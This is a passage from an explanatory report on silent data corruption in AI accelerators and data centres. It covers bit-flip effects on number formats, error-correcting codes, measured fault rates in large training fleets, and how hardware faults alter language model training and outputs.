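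Vavelidou and colleagues then used the same idea to look for real defects. They altered ordinary programs to run instructions twice and compare the results, then ran them on more than 3,000 Google servers known or suspected to be defective. The tests found 100 defective servers. Of those they analysed, only one produced errors in tests of a single instruction. The others produced errors only with longer sequences, in some cases whole programs. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the workload that had first raised an alarm on GPUs at ByteDance, one GPU might fail every time and another in only 0.000001 percent of the repetitions.

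This makes it hard to confirm the hardware assumption by testing a chip before use. Passing a test shows that the chip computed correctly under the test's conditions, but the next program may create different ones.

The effect of a fault also depends on its location. A fault in memory leaves a stored value wrong until something overwrites it. A fault in arithmetic logic turns correct inputs into a wrong result, and may do so differently each time. A fault in control logic, which schedules work and routes data, can make the chip skip an operation even if every memory cell and multiplier works.

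### What one flipped bit does to a number

The damage from a bit flip depends on how the chip represents numbers. To save memory, developers often store weights as 8-bit integers in two's complement. The top bit, or sign bit, counts for −128, and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 85 is 01010101, because 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. If the sign bit flips, the pattern becomes 11010101, which is −128 + 85 = −43. If the lowest bit flips instead, 85 becomes 84. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, use the flip from 85 to −43 to show how one changed bit can change a network's answer.

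The network multiplies each stored integer by a fixed step size to recover an approximate weight. With a step of 0.01, the stored 85 stands for a weight of 0.85, and the flip changes it to −0.43. This error is serious but limited, because a single flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, and the result always stays between −128 and 127 steps.

Floating-point formats have no such protection. The bfloat16 format, which Google developed for machine learning and which many accelerators support, has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number E, and seven fraction bits that form a whole number F. Apart from some special cases, its value is

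(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

For 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 and F is 0, since 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and changes the number to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes F from 0 to 1 and the number to 0.5 × (1 + 1/128), or about 0.504.

| Format | Original number | Flipped bit | Result |
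|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 85 | Lowest | 84 |
| 8-bit integer | 85 | Sign | −43 |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | About 0.504 |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | Sign | −0.5 |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | Top exponent bit | Infinity |
| bfloat16 | 4 | Top exponent bit | About 1.2 × 10^−38 |

In the last row, the same flip shrinks a larger number almost to zero, because its top exponent bit is already 1. Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, so the flip usually makes a weight much larger, which is the dangerous direction.

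Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have eight exponent bits. In the fault-injection experiments of *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), flipping the top exponent bit silently corrupted the output in up to 23.4 percent of cases for the language model GPT-2 and 24.2 percent for Llama 3.2. These rates were 26.5 and 95.8 times those for low-order bits. Flipping the sign bit did far less damage.

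### The standard fault models

Nobody can simulate every transistor of an accelerator while it runs a large neural network, so researchers choose a simplified fault model.

| Fault model | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | One stored or computed bit changes once | Errors in several bits, repeated errors, skipped operations |
| Multiple bit flips | Several bits change, up to a stated number and sometimes only in neighbouring positions | Larger or more scattered errors, and faults that keep returning |
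| Stuck-at | One wire in a circuit always carries 0, or always carries 1 | Wires that touch, signals that arrive late, defects that appear only at some voltages or temperatures |
| Timing error | A signal arrives too late, and the circuit records an old or unfinished value | Changes to stored data, and defects that give wrong results at any speed |
| Arbitrary wrong output | A faulty unit may return any value | How likely each value is, and any failure outside the units assumed to be faulty |

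The single bit flip is a reasonable model of a particle strike. Mitra and colleagues note that models of radiation-induced errors in flip-flops have been checked against real hardware, but that no accurate models exist for manufacturing defects. They call the stuck-at model, which manufacturers have long used to design their tests, "grossly inaccurate".

A single physical defect can also have effects very different from a single bit flip. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied these effects at the chip maker NVIDIA in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They simulated a data-centre GPU in detail, reduced to two of its processing blocks, and held one wire at a time at a constant 0 or 1 while 63 small programs ran. The simulations took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption, containing some 600 million wrong values in total.

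About 51 percent of those values were zeros and 48 percent were other ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1 percent were infinities or "not a number", the code that floating-point formats use for an undefined result. Programs often check for these special values to detect errors, but that check would have missed almost all of the errors here. Of the ordinary-looking wrong numbers, fewer than 40 percent differed from the correct value in a single bit. Tung and colleagues contrast this with the 72 to 98 percent reported for ordinary processors. The errors also recurred at regular intervals in memory because a GPU handles data in groups. Many fault-injection experiments instead place errors at random.

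Some of these proportions depend on the set-up. The output memory started with zeros, so an operation that never ran left a zero. In a working program, it might leave an old result instead, which would be harder to recognise. The percentages also count wrong values rather than faults, which gives more weight to control faults, since a single one often spoiled between 20 and 75 percent of a block's output. The experiment also relied on the stuck-at model that Mitra and colleagues criticise. Tung and colleagues reply that the pattern of errors depends mainly on how the circuit is connected, so other local defects should leave similar errors, though they accept that some may spread further. This is plausible for the pattern of errors, but it does not show how often each kind of defect occurs in real chips.

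A fault model that covers too few kinds of fault can make a system look safer than it is. *AFarePart* (2025), a method for dividing a neural network among several small accelerators, concentrates on flips in the lowest-order bits of stored integers and excludes permanent defects. It lists timing violations as a cause of the faults it models, but in *CREATE*'s simulation the serious timing errors occurred in the high-order bits. Flipping the lowest bit of an eight-bit signed integer can change 85 to 84, while flipping the highest changes 85 to −43, and a network that tolerates the first error may not tolerate the second.

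At the other extreme, a model can allow a faulty unit to return anything. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment close to this, in which an adder or multiplier returned a random result whenever a timing error occurred. This is a weaker test because it samples only some of the possible values, while a proof about arbitrary outputs has to cover the worst of them. Such a proof would hold for almost any physical cause, but it needs a limit on how many units fail at once, and evidence about the hardware to justify that limit.

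### What error-correcting codes cover

Computers protect memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), which store extra bits calculated from the data. The simplest method adds one parity bit that makes the total number of 1s even. If a bit flips, the total becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its position.

Several overlapping parity bits can reveal the position too. Take four data bits, 1011, and put them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a word. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits, each of which makes the number of 1s in its own group even:

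| Parity bit in position | Group of positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The word is then 0110011. If position 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 each contain an odd number of 1s and group 1 does not. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, so the decoder flips position 6 back. This corrects any single error because every position belongs to a different combination of groups.

An eighth bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. One flip makes that total odd, while two flips leave it even but make at least one group wrong, so the decoder reports an error it cannot repair. This scheme is called single-error correction with double-error detection, or SEC-DED. A common version for servers protects 64 data bits with 8 extra bits.

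Three flips can make the decoder return the wrong data. If positions 5, 6 and 7 all flip, the total is odd and only group 4 is wrong. The decoder treats this as a single error in position 4, flips that bit, and returns 1100 instead of 1011. Four flips in the right places turn one valid word into another, so no check fails.

Such clusters used to be rare, but *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory faults increasingly affect 8 to 32 bits in a single access, because neighbouring cells share circuits that can wear out or fail. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which supplies all the data on a channel from a single device, so a failure of that device can affect the whole channel. Server memory can spread data over several chips and survive the loss of one. High-bandwidth memory also typically has room for only 2 extra bytes per 32 bytes of data, half the usual proportion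 in server memory.

Manufacturers have responded by adding codes inside the memory chip and on the link to the processor, but the layers can interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of a simple single-error code inside the chip combined with SEC-DED outside it. The inner code turned about 45 percent of double errors into triple errors by flipping a third bit, and the outer code then miscorrected about 55 percent of those. About a quarter of double errors therefore became silent, although SEC-DED alone would have detected them. The current DDR5 standard for server memory restricts where the inner code may introduce such an extra error.

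*Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* uses neutron-beam tests to propose error-correcting codes that reduce the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SEC-DED. Strong error correction can therefore support the hardware assumption for stored weights.

ECC detects changes to stored data, but it can't detect that the processor calculated the wrong number in the first place. Suppose a defective multiplier receives 6 and 7 and returns 43. The memory system calculates the extra bits ECC uses for 43 and stores them with it, and every later check confirms that the stored number is still 43. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that the GPUs' memory had ECC and was not the source of the silent errors.

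Some processors check arithmetic separately by comparing remainders. For example, 6 × 7 should be divisible by 3 because 6 is, so the check would reject 43, but it would accept 45, which is also wrong. A processor can instead duplicate a whole circuit and compare every result, but this more than doubles the circuit's area and energy use. Because neural networks consist mostly of arithmetic, memory protection does not cover much of their computation.

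### From one chip to a fleet

Engineers state failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. Multiplying a device's FIT rate by the number of devices in a fleet and dividing by a billion gives the fleet's expected failures per hour.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports that its monitoring system detected 18 incidents of silent data corruption in 35 million GPU-hours of training, a rate of about 514 FIT. One GPU with that rate would have an incident about every 222 years. A cluster of 10,000 such GPUs would have an expected 514 × 10,000 / 1,000,000,000, or about 0.005, incidents per hour, which is roughly one every eight days. The actual rate may be higher, because the count includes only the incidents that the system detected.

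The calculation uses the same rate for every GPU. That is a fair approximation for particle strikes on identical chips in one building. Defects, however, are concentrated in a few devices, and the monitoring system traced the problems to 13 faulty GPUs. Mitra and colleagues tested accelerators already known to be defective and measured a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days for a single chip.

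## How often do AI data centres compute wrong answers without noticing?

Early research on silent data corruption in processors focused mostly on radiation or artificially injected faults and suggested that such errors were about one in a million. In 2021, engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) reported that processors in their data centres were miscalculating far more often because of defects in particular chips.

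### The first reports

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described "mercurial cores" at Google. A core is one of the units in a processor that run programs independently. A mercurial core has a small manufacturing defect that occasionally makes it return a wrong result, though it otherwise seems to work normally. According to the summary *#18 Cores that don't count* (2021), Google noticed the problem after a harmless software change made its servers use certain instructions more often. Wrong results began to appear, all from a small number of machines.

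One of these cores encrypted data incorrectly. According to Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*, Hochschild said that "only it could decrypt what it had wrongly encrypted". Encrypting a message and decrypting it on the same core would therefore not have revealed the fault.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files went missing. A program calculated the size of each compressed file and skipped any file whose size was zero. The calculation returned zero for some files that were not empty, so the program never wrote their contents to the database. The logs of the machine responsible contained nothing unusual.

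The engineers eventually traced the problem to core 59 of one processor, which returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53. The same core correctly returned 142 for 1.1^52 and 1,692 for 1.1^78. It gave the same right and wrong answers every time, which would not happen with a particle strike.

Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors, or very roughly one machine in a thousand. Google estimated a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. A server contains many cores, so Google's rate would be far lower per core.

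### Meta's and Google's figures for AI training

Meta published a similar estimate for its newer hardware in July 2025. The company put silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for classic soft errors, and linked the increase to denser circuits in accelerators. The estimate has no time period, so it is closer to the share of defective devices than to an error rate.

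Meta uses three systems to look for devices that silently compute wrong answers. Fleetscanner runs targeted tests during server maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet, so a defect that appears just after a test can go unnoticed for weeks. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel analyses exceptions raised by applications, such as crashes, for patterns that point to a particular core, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41 percent. However, it can only detect errors that cause exceptions, and a wrong number that looks plausible may never cause one.

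Error rates are clearer for large training jobs, where the number of GPUs and the running time are known. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,000 GPUs working in step, so a single failure could force the whole job to restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. It attributes about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that six came from silent data corruption. That is one every nine days for the whole job, or about 290 per billion GPU-hours.

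*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) has since provided data on a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical problems, including silent corruption, accounted for 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent of the unexpected ones. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. Meta's automated systems often handled other hardware failures well, but the numerical problems often needed manual investigation, which took from several hours to several days.

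Google trains its Gemini models on its own accelerators, called TPUs. Its first report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), describes silent corruption as extremely rare, but Google expected it to affect training "every week or two" at Gemini's scale. Google made the training deterministic, so the same step with the same inputs always gives exactly the same result on healthy hardware. Engineers could then repeat a calculation to find which machine had got it wrong. They also ran tests on idle machines.

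*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google automated the repetition for a later model. The system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from the individual chips. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats involved real hardware corruption, which is 0.015 percent of all steps, or about one in 6,700. The system usually identified a faulty chip within a few minutes, whereas finding one in earlier runs could take many hours.

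One corrupted step in 6,700 may be much more often than every week or two. If each step took ten seconds, an assumption made only for illustration, a corrupted step would occur about every 19 hours. But the later run used different chips, and a single faulty chip could corrupt several steps before the system removed it. Better detection would also raise the count even if the hardware had not changed. Both figures omit errors that never made the metrics look suspicious.

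### Memory errors on A100 and H100 GPUs

Errors that the hardware reports are easier to count than those it misses. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke et al., 2025) analyses logs covering 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Delta has 448 A100 and 608 H100 GPUs, two generations of NVIDIA accelerator.

The A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors in 9.6 million GPU-hours, and the H100s had 24 in 2.1 million, or about 3,500 and 11,400 errors per billion GPU-hours. Most of the difference is due to memory size, since each H100 in the system has 96 gigabytes and each A100 only 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was 24 percent shorter on the H100. The H100 figures are less certain because they cover only 146 days.

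These rates are much higher than the rates of silent corruption in the training jobs, but they count errors that the GPU's error-correcting code detected. The program using the bad data generally crashed instead of continuing with a wrong number. The logs contain no arithmetic errors of the kind that Facebook found on core 59. The logs would still be useful if GPUs with many memory errors also tended to miscalculate, but evidence from ByteDance suggests that these GPUs do not.

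### ByteDance's defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs. Ten failed checks during stress tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 were found during live training, when jobs crashed or behaved strangely.

Only a quarter of the faults appeared before deployment, so testing each GPU only on arrival would miss most of them. The vendor's analysis suggested that repeated heavy computation had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance.

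The errors also depended on the number format. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in several formats on four of the GPUs. All four failed in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and two also failed with 8-bit integers. But all four gave correct results in bfloat16, the format used for most language-model training, so testing only in that format would have missed the faults.

Whether a defective GPU made errors could also depend on the input values. In 32-bit tests on three defective GPUs, two made errors across the whole range of inputs, while the third made them only within certain ranges. The third GPU's errors were also small, averaging less than 0.001, and later calculations can easily mask errors of that size.

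Ordinary monitoring did not distinguish the defective GPUs from healthy ones. Their status registers, performance counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same, and the number of errors caught by ECC did not correlate with silent corruption. Memory logs like Delta's therefore cannot be used to identify which GPUs miscalculate.

A second ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, did find a memory fault, however. On one GPU, a single bit of a stored number flipped between the two halves of a training step. ECC should correct any single flip, but it reported no error, which suggests that the ECC protection had failed.

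Standard tests missed most of the defective GPUs. NVIDIA's diagnostic tools found 30 percent, a widely used stress test called GPU-Burn found 20 percent, and a research tool that searches for inputs likely to expose errors found 37.5 percent. Hardware Sentinel, the Meta system that relies on exceptions, found 17.5 percent. Zheng and colleagues explain that it is too late by the time a GPU's logs look abnormal.

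These percentages do not apply to all defective GPUs, since many had already been screened. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, the vendor's tests caught two of eight faulty machines, although earlier work at ByteDance had put their success rate at about 70 percent. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the strict stress tests that all eight machines had passed before entering service. Screening removes the defects that are easy to find, so those that remain tend to be harder to detect.

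### Diagnosis by replay

When a training job goes wrong, engineers usually suspect the software first. In one case, engineers at ByteDance started ten runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. The training error jumped in six runs and stayed normal in the other four. The jumps also came at different steps, whereas a software bug would typically cause trouble at the same step each time. The engineers halted the training and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

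Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to speed up this diagnosis. It repeats the exact workload that raised the alarm, with the same data and starting point, because a simpler test might not trigger the fault. Healthy GPUs must then produce identical results, down to the last bit. This is difficult to arrange because rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions, and thousands of GPUs normally combine their results in whatever order is fastest. ByteDance keeps that order fixed, along with the random choices used in training, with almost no loss of speed.

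SDCHunter divides the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. Each half calculates short fingerprints of its intermediate results, and a mismatch shows which group of GPUs contains the fault. Operators remove that group and restart the job on the remaining machines within about an hour. SDCHunter then compares the suspect group with a healthy one, layer by layer, until it finds the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it. This second stage also takes less than an hour and does not hold up the training job.

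Recording every intermediate result from the start would be far slower. It can also hide the fault. On two defective GPUs, heavy monitoring changed the timing of the calculation enough to make errors less frequent.

SDCHunter has resolved 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected 100 percent of the GPUs confirmed as defective, but that total excludes any defective GPU that nobody suspected. When they injected faults themselves, and so knew the true number, it detected 91 percent.

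SDCHunter also needs an alarm to start from, and most silent errors do not cause one. The monitor in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* instead checks a sample of calculations throughout training, and slowed the jobs by only 0.86 percent. Only three of the 18 incidents it detected had caused a visible failure, such as an undefined result, so the other 15 might have gone unnoticed without it. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the network the monitor did not cover, and the authors say they cannot rule out others.

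### Radiation tests for accelerators in orbit

ByteDance reproduced all 18 incidents on the same GPUs, so it attributes them to lasting defects rather than cosmic rays. Radiation could cause a larger share of such errors in orbit, where it is much stronger and where several companies want to build AI data centres.

Google tested one of its TPUs by placing a working system in a beam of 67 MeV protons at a cyclotron in California (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). On average, every 44 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation dose) caused one memory error that ECC could detect but not correct, and every 5,000 rad caused one system crash.

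A satellite in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. At that dose, each chip would have three or four uncorrectable memory errors a year and crash about once every 33 years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have more than 90 uncorrectable memory errors a day and a crash on most days. These projections are rough because the test used protons of a single energy, while protons in orbit have many different energies.

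Permanent damage seems less of a problem. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* reports that the memory began to behave irregularly only after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission. No chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rad.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-resistant chips for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. It proposes managing bit errors with error-correcting codes, or with procedures that detect errors and recover from them. An orbital data centre would need such procedures even if it used the codes, because the codes do not cover arithmetic.

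Google's figures for memory errors and crashes cover events that someone would notice. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports both outages and silently wrong outputs from a small image-recognition network run on an unprotected accelerator in a proton beam. During the silent errors, the program kept running, and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings showed no anomaly.

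All nine episodes in that experiment began under a beam 4 centimetres wide, which also hit the memory and other parts of the board, and none began under a 2-centimetre beam centred on the main chip. The order of the runs and the radiation dose also differed between the two beams, so Memon and colleagues do not conclude that the memory caused the episodes.

### Rates with different denominators

The main figures for silent corruption on the ground do not share a common unit:

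| Source | Count | Measured over |
|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Hundreds of defective processors | Hundreds of thousands of machines |
| Meta, 2025 | One fault | A thousand devices |
| Altenbernd and colleagues, on Llama 3 | Six interruptions | Up to 16,000 GPUs for 54 days |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | 37 interruptions, from seven servers | A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs |
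| *Gemini* | One event | One or two weeks of training |
| *Gemini 2.5* | One corrupted step | About 6,700 steps |
| *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* | 18 incidents, from 13 GPUs | 35 million GPU-hours |

Converting faulty GPUs per GPU-hour into faulty GPUs per thousand requires knowing how many GPUs were running. ByteDance's 35 million GPU-hours could represent 10,000 GPUs running for about five months, in which case the 13 faulty GPUs would be 1.3 per thousand, close to Meta's estimate. They could also represent 40,000 GPUs running for five weeks, in which case the rate would be about 0.3 per thousand.

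During 54 days of Llama 3 training, hardware failures interrupted the run about every four hours, counting only the 78 percent of unexpected interruptions that Meta attributed to hardware. Zheng and colleagues write that there was a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, but that is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and those unrelated to hardware.

The rate also depends on what counts as one event. Meta's 37 interruptions came from seven servers, so counting interruptions gives a rate about five times as high as counting faulty servers. A single interruption may follow one wrong number or millions.

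How errors are detected can make an even larger difference. If ByteDance had counted only the three incidents that caused visible failures, its rate would have been about 86 per billion GPU-hours instead of 514. Llama 3's rate of 290 lies between the two, but this does not show that Meta's GPUs were better or worse than ByteDance's.

A fleet's rate of silent errors also changes over time. ByteDance detected 13 incidents in the first half of its monitoring period and only five in the second, as it found and removed faulty GPUs. The rate therefore depends partly on how well the operator maintains the fleet, and might be higher for another operator with identical chips. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot but corrupted data again a month later.

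A proof that includes a probability of hardware error needs an upper limit on that probability for the chips that will run the system. The published figures are closer to lower limits, because they include only detected errors. They are also averages over large fleets, and they poorly predict the error rate of any particular chip because a few defective chips cause most of the errors.

The AI training figures also come from jobs where engineers had strong reasons to look for errors and could repeat a suspicious step. A guarantee about a deployed AI system mostly concerns inference, where the system usually computes an answer once and sends it to a user. Meta warns that a defective device used for inference can affect thousands of people, and that finding it requires costly monitoring. None of these operators' figures show how many of a deployed model's answers per million are silently wrong.

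## What does a hardware fault do to a model's training and its answers?

Most hardware errors disappear inside the network before they affect an answer, so hardware error rates alone are not enough to work out how many of a model's answers are wrong. The rest can crash the program, turn its output into gibberish or put a mistake into a fluent answer. During training, an error can also change the weights and so affect every answer the finished model gives.

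### How an error spreads or dies out

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through a few dozen blocks of layers. Each block first combines information from different tokens, a step called attention, and then processes each token's list separately. After the last block, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. In the simplest setting, it adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats the process.

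Small errors can disappear at several points. If a fault changes an intermediate result from 1 to 1.001, the chip rounds it back to 1 when storing it in bfloat16, because the next number that format can represent is about 1.008. The network also applies an activation function between matrix multiplications. The simplest one replaces every negative number with 0, so an error that changes −3 to −5 has no effect. Most language models use smoother functions that push large negative numbers towards 0.

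Each result is also a sum of thousands of products, so one slightly wrong weight usually changes it very little. Even if the change reaches the final scores, the model outputs the same token unless another token now scores higher.

Normalisation limits the size of large errors, but it can still lose most of the information about a token. A common version divides every number in a token's list by the list's root mean square, a measure of the numbers' typical size. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) has a root mean square of 1. If a fault changes the first number to 1,000, the root mean square rises to about 500, and the normalised list is roughly (2, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002). The faulty number is now an ordinary size, but the three correct numbers are close to zero.

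Blocks also have residual connections, which add a block's output to its input instead of replacing it. A moderately wrong output then alters the list without erasing what was already there, and later blocks can partly correct it. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested this by injecting the same kind of fault into different blocks of Phi, a small Microsoft model. Accuracy on a set of science questions was 85.2 percent without faults, 81.3 to 82.2 percent for faults in the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3 percent for faults in the last three. The difference between blocks is small but consistent with the explanation, since fewer blocks remain to correct an error near the end.

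A wrong weight generally does more harm than a wrong activation, because the model uses the weight for every token. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) traces an example of each. The wrong weight corrupted one number in every token's list, and the next layer spread the error to all the other numbers. The wrong activation corrupted only one token's list, and the next normalisation step masked the error.

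### Why a few bits do most of the damage

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated the average effect of random flips in stored weights. Suppose a network stores its weights as B-bit integers, and each bit flips independently with a small probability p. If flips are rare, the expected squared error in a weighted sum of inputs x₁ to xₙ is approximately

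p × (4^B − 1)/3 × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²).

For 8-bit weights, the middle factor is 21,845. The sign bit contributes 128², or 16,384, which is three quarters of the total. For 4-bit weights the factor is only 85, but this overstates their advantage because the formula measures errors in steps. If the 4-bit weights cover the same range as the 8-bit ones, each step is 16 times as large, and the factor measured in 8-bit steps is 85 × 16², or 21,760.

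The main advantage of integers is their fixed range. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a weight of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the 4-bit and 8-bit integer versions kept nearly all their accuracy, while the bfloat16 version lost more. In floating-point formats, a few flips in the high exponent bits cause most of the average damage.

Huang and colleagues measured this in float16, a 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits than bfloat16. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 84.0 percent without faults and 62.8 percent when the top exponent bit flipped. It scored at least 80.5 percent when any other bit flipped. A single random flip has a one in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, so most flips have little visible effect.

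Bacellar and colleagues warn that their formula assumes that bits flip independently. A defective wire or memory row can corrupt many numbers together, which makes widespread damage more likely than the formula predicts.

### Harmless, broken and plausible answers

The share of harmless faults depends on where researchers inject them. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* flipped bits in the results of instructions on a real GPU while it ran six small language models. One flip was harmless in roughly 70 to 85 percent of runs, depending on the model, and caused a crash or a silently wrong output in the rest. With eight flips, more than 75 percent of runs went wrong.

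Most of that increase came from crashes. More than 90 percent of the crashes involved attempts to use invalid memory addresses, which can happen when a bit flip changes an address instead of a weight or activation. Crashes also prevented some silent errors, because a run that crashes returns no answer.

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults into weights and activations. Across all tests, performance fell by an average of 2.28 percent and by at most 13.09 percent. They also sorted wrong answers to school maths problems into distorted ones, which contained repeated or meaningless text, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally. Two flipped bits in a weight distorted about 13 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs, the only case where distorted answers outnumbered subtly wrong ones. Faults in the model's calculations distorted only about 1 percent.

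In one subtly wrong answer, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step. The model carried the mistake through the remaining steps and gave the wrong final number, though the text still read like a normal solution.

The number of subtly wrong answers may overstate the effect of the faults. Sun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the correct one, but the model sometimes makes mistakes on healthy hardware too. Comparing these answers with the ones the same model gives without the faults would separate the mistakes caused by the faults from the model's usual ones.

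Models can also recover from an error in their written reasoning. When Sun and colleagues injected faults into the calculations behind the reasoning but not the final answer, accuracy on the maths problems barely changed. The models were more vulnerable when they had to answer without showing their reasoning. Wrong weights did more damage in both cases.

Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial and found accuracy losses of up to about five percentage points across three models and 13 tasks. In multiple-choice tests, a calculation error did the most harm at the first token the model generated, because that token is usually its answer, and later faults had almost no effect. In one maths problem, faults at most points in the solution changed nothing, but faults at two tokens reduced accuracy by up to 10 percent. A fault sometimes made a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese.

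It is unclear whether larger models are more robust to hardware faults. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* found that the larger of two models in the same family masked more faults, but the largest model it tested had only 3.2 billion weights. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend among five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Only the first experiment counted crashes, so the results do not directly conflict.

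Plausible wrong answers matter most for a safety property because operators can notice a crash or a page of repeated words and discard the output. If a fault makes a power-grid controller order an increase instead of a decrease, the command may look normal. A gatekeeper could reject it only if the safety check covers that mistake. A specification usually applies to every permitted input, so a single wrong answer can violate it even if average accuracy hardly changes.

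None of these three studies measured safety behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Their benchmarks covered general knowledge, maths, translation, programming and similar skills, so a 2 percent accuracy loss on them does not establish how often a fault would make a model break a safety rule.

### Training on defective machines

Training tries to reduce a measure of error called the loss. After each forward pass on a batch of examples, the program works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

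For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests by silently computing wrong results. They trained the same models on these and on 15 healthy machines, with the same code, data and random choices. The healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference on the faulty machines came from a hardware defect.

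To measure individual errors, Ma and colleagues compared the defective machine's result with the correct one after each attention and feed-forward step, the two main parts of a block. They then substituted the correct result so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst, 2.9 percent of the numbers from the attention step were wrong, while on some others fewer than one in a billion were. The errors often came in bursts, and on several machines the wrong numbers differed from the correct ones by more than 100 times the correct value.

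The effect on whole gradients was much smaller. In a test that restored the correct weights after every step, the largest difference between a defective machine's gradient and the correct one was 5.1 percent of the correct gradient's size.

When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the loss stayed almost identical to that on a healthy machine, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. On one defective machine, the weights matched exactly for 450 steps before they began to diverge. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though the machines' error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues suggest that an error pushes training onto a slightly different path, and that the shape of the loss landscape (how the loss changes as the weights change) then determines how quickly the paths separate.

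The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of questions. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular task. Most models fine-tuned on defective machines scored about as well as those from healthy ones, but they often gave different answers. On maths questions, models from 11 defective machines gave different answers from the healthy machine's model 32 to 42 percent of the time. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 57 percent of the answers, so the hardware errors had effects comparable to ordinary randomness in training.

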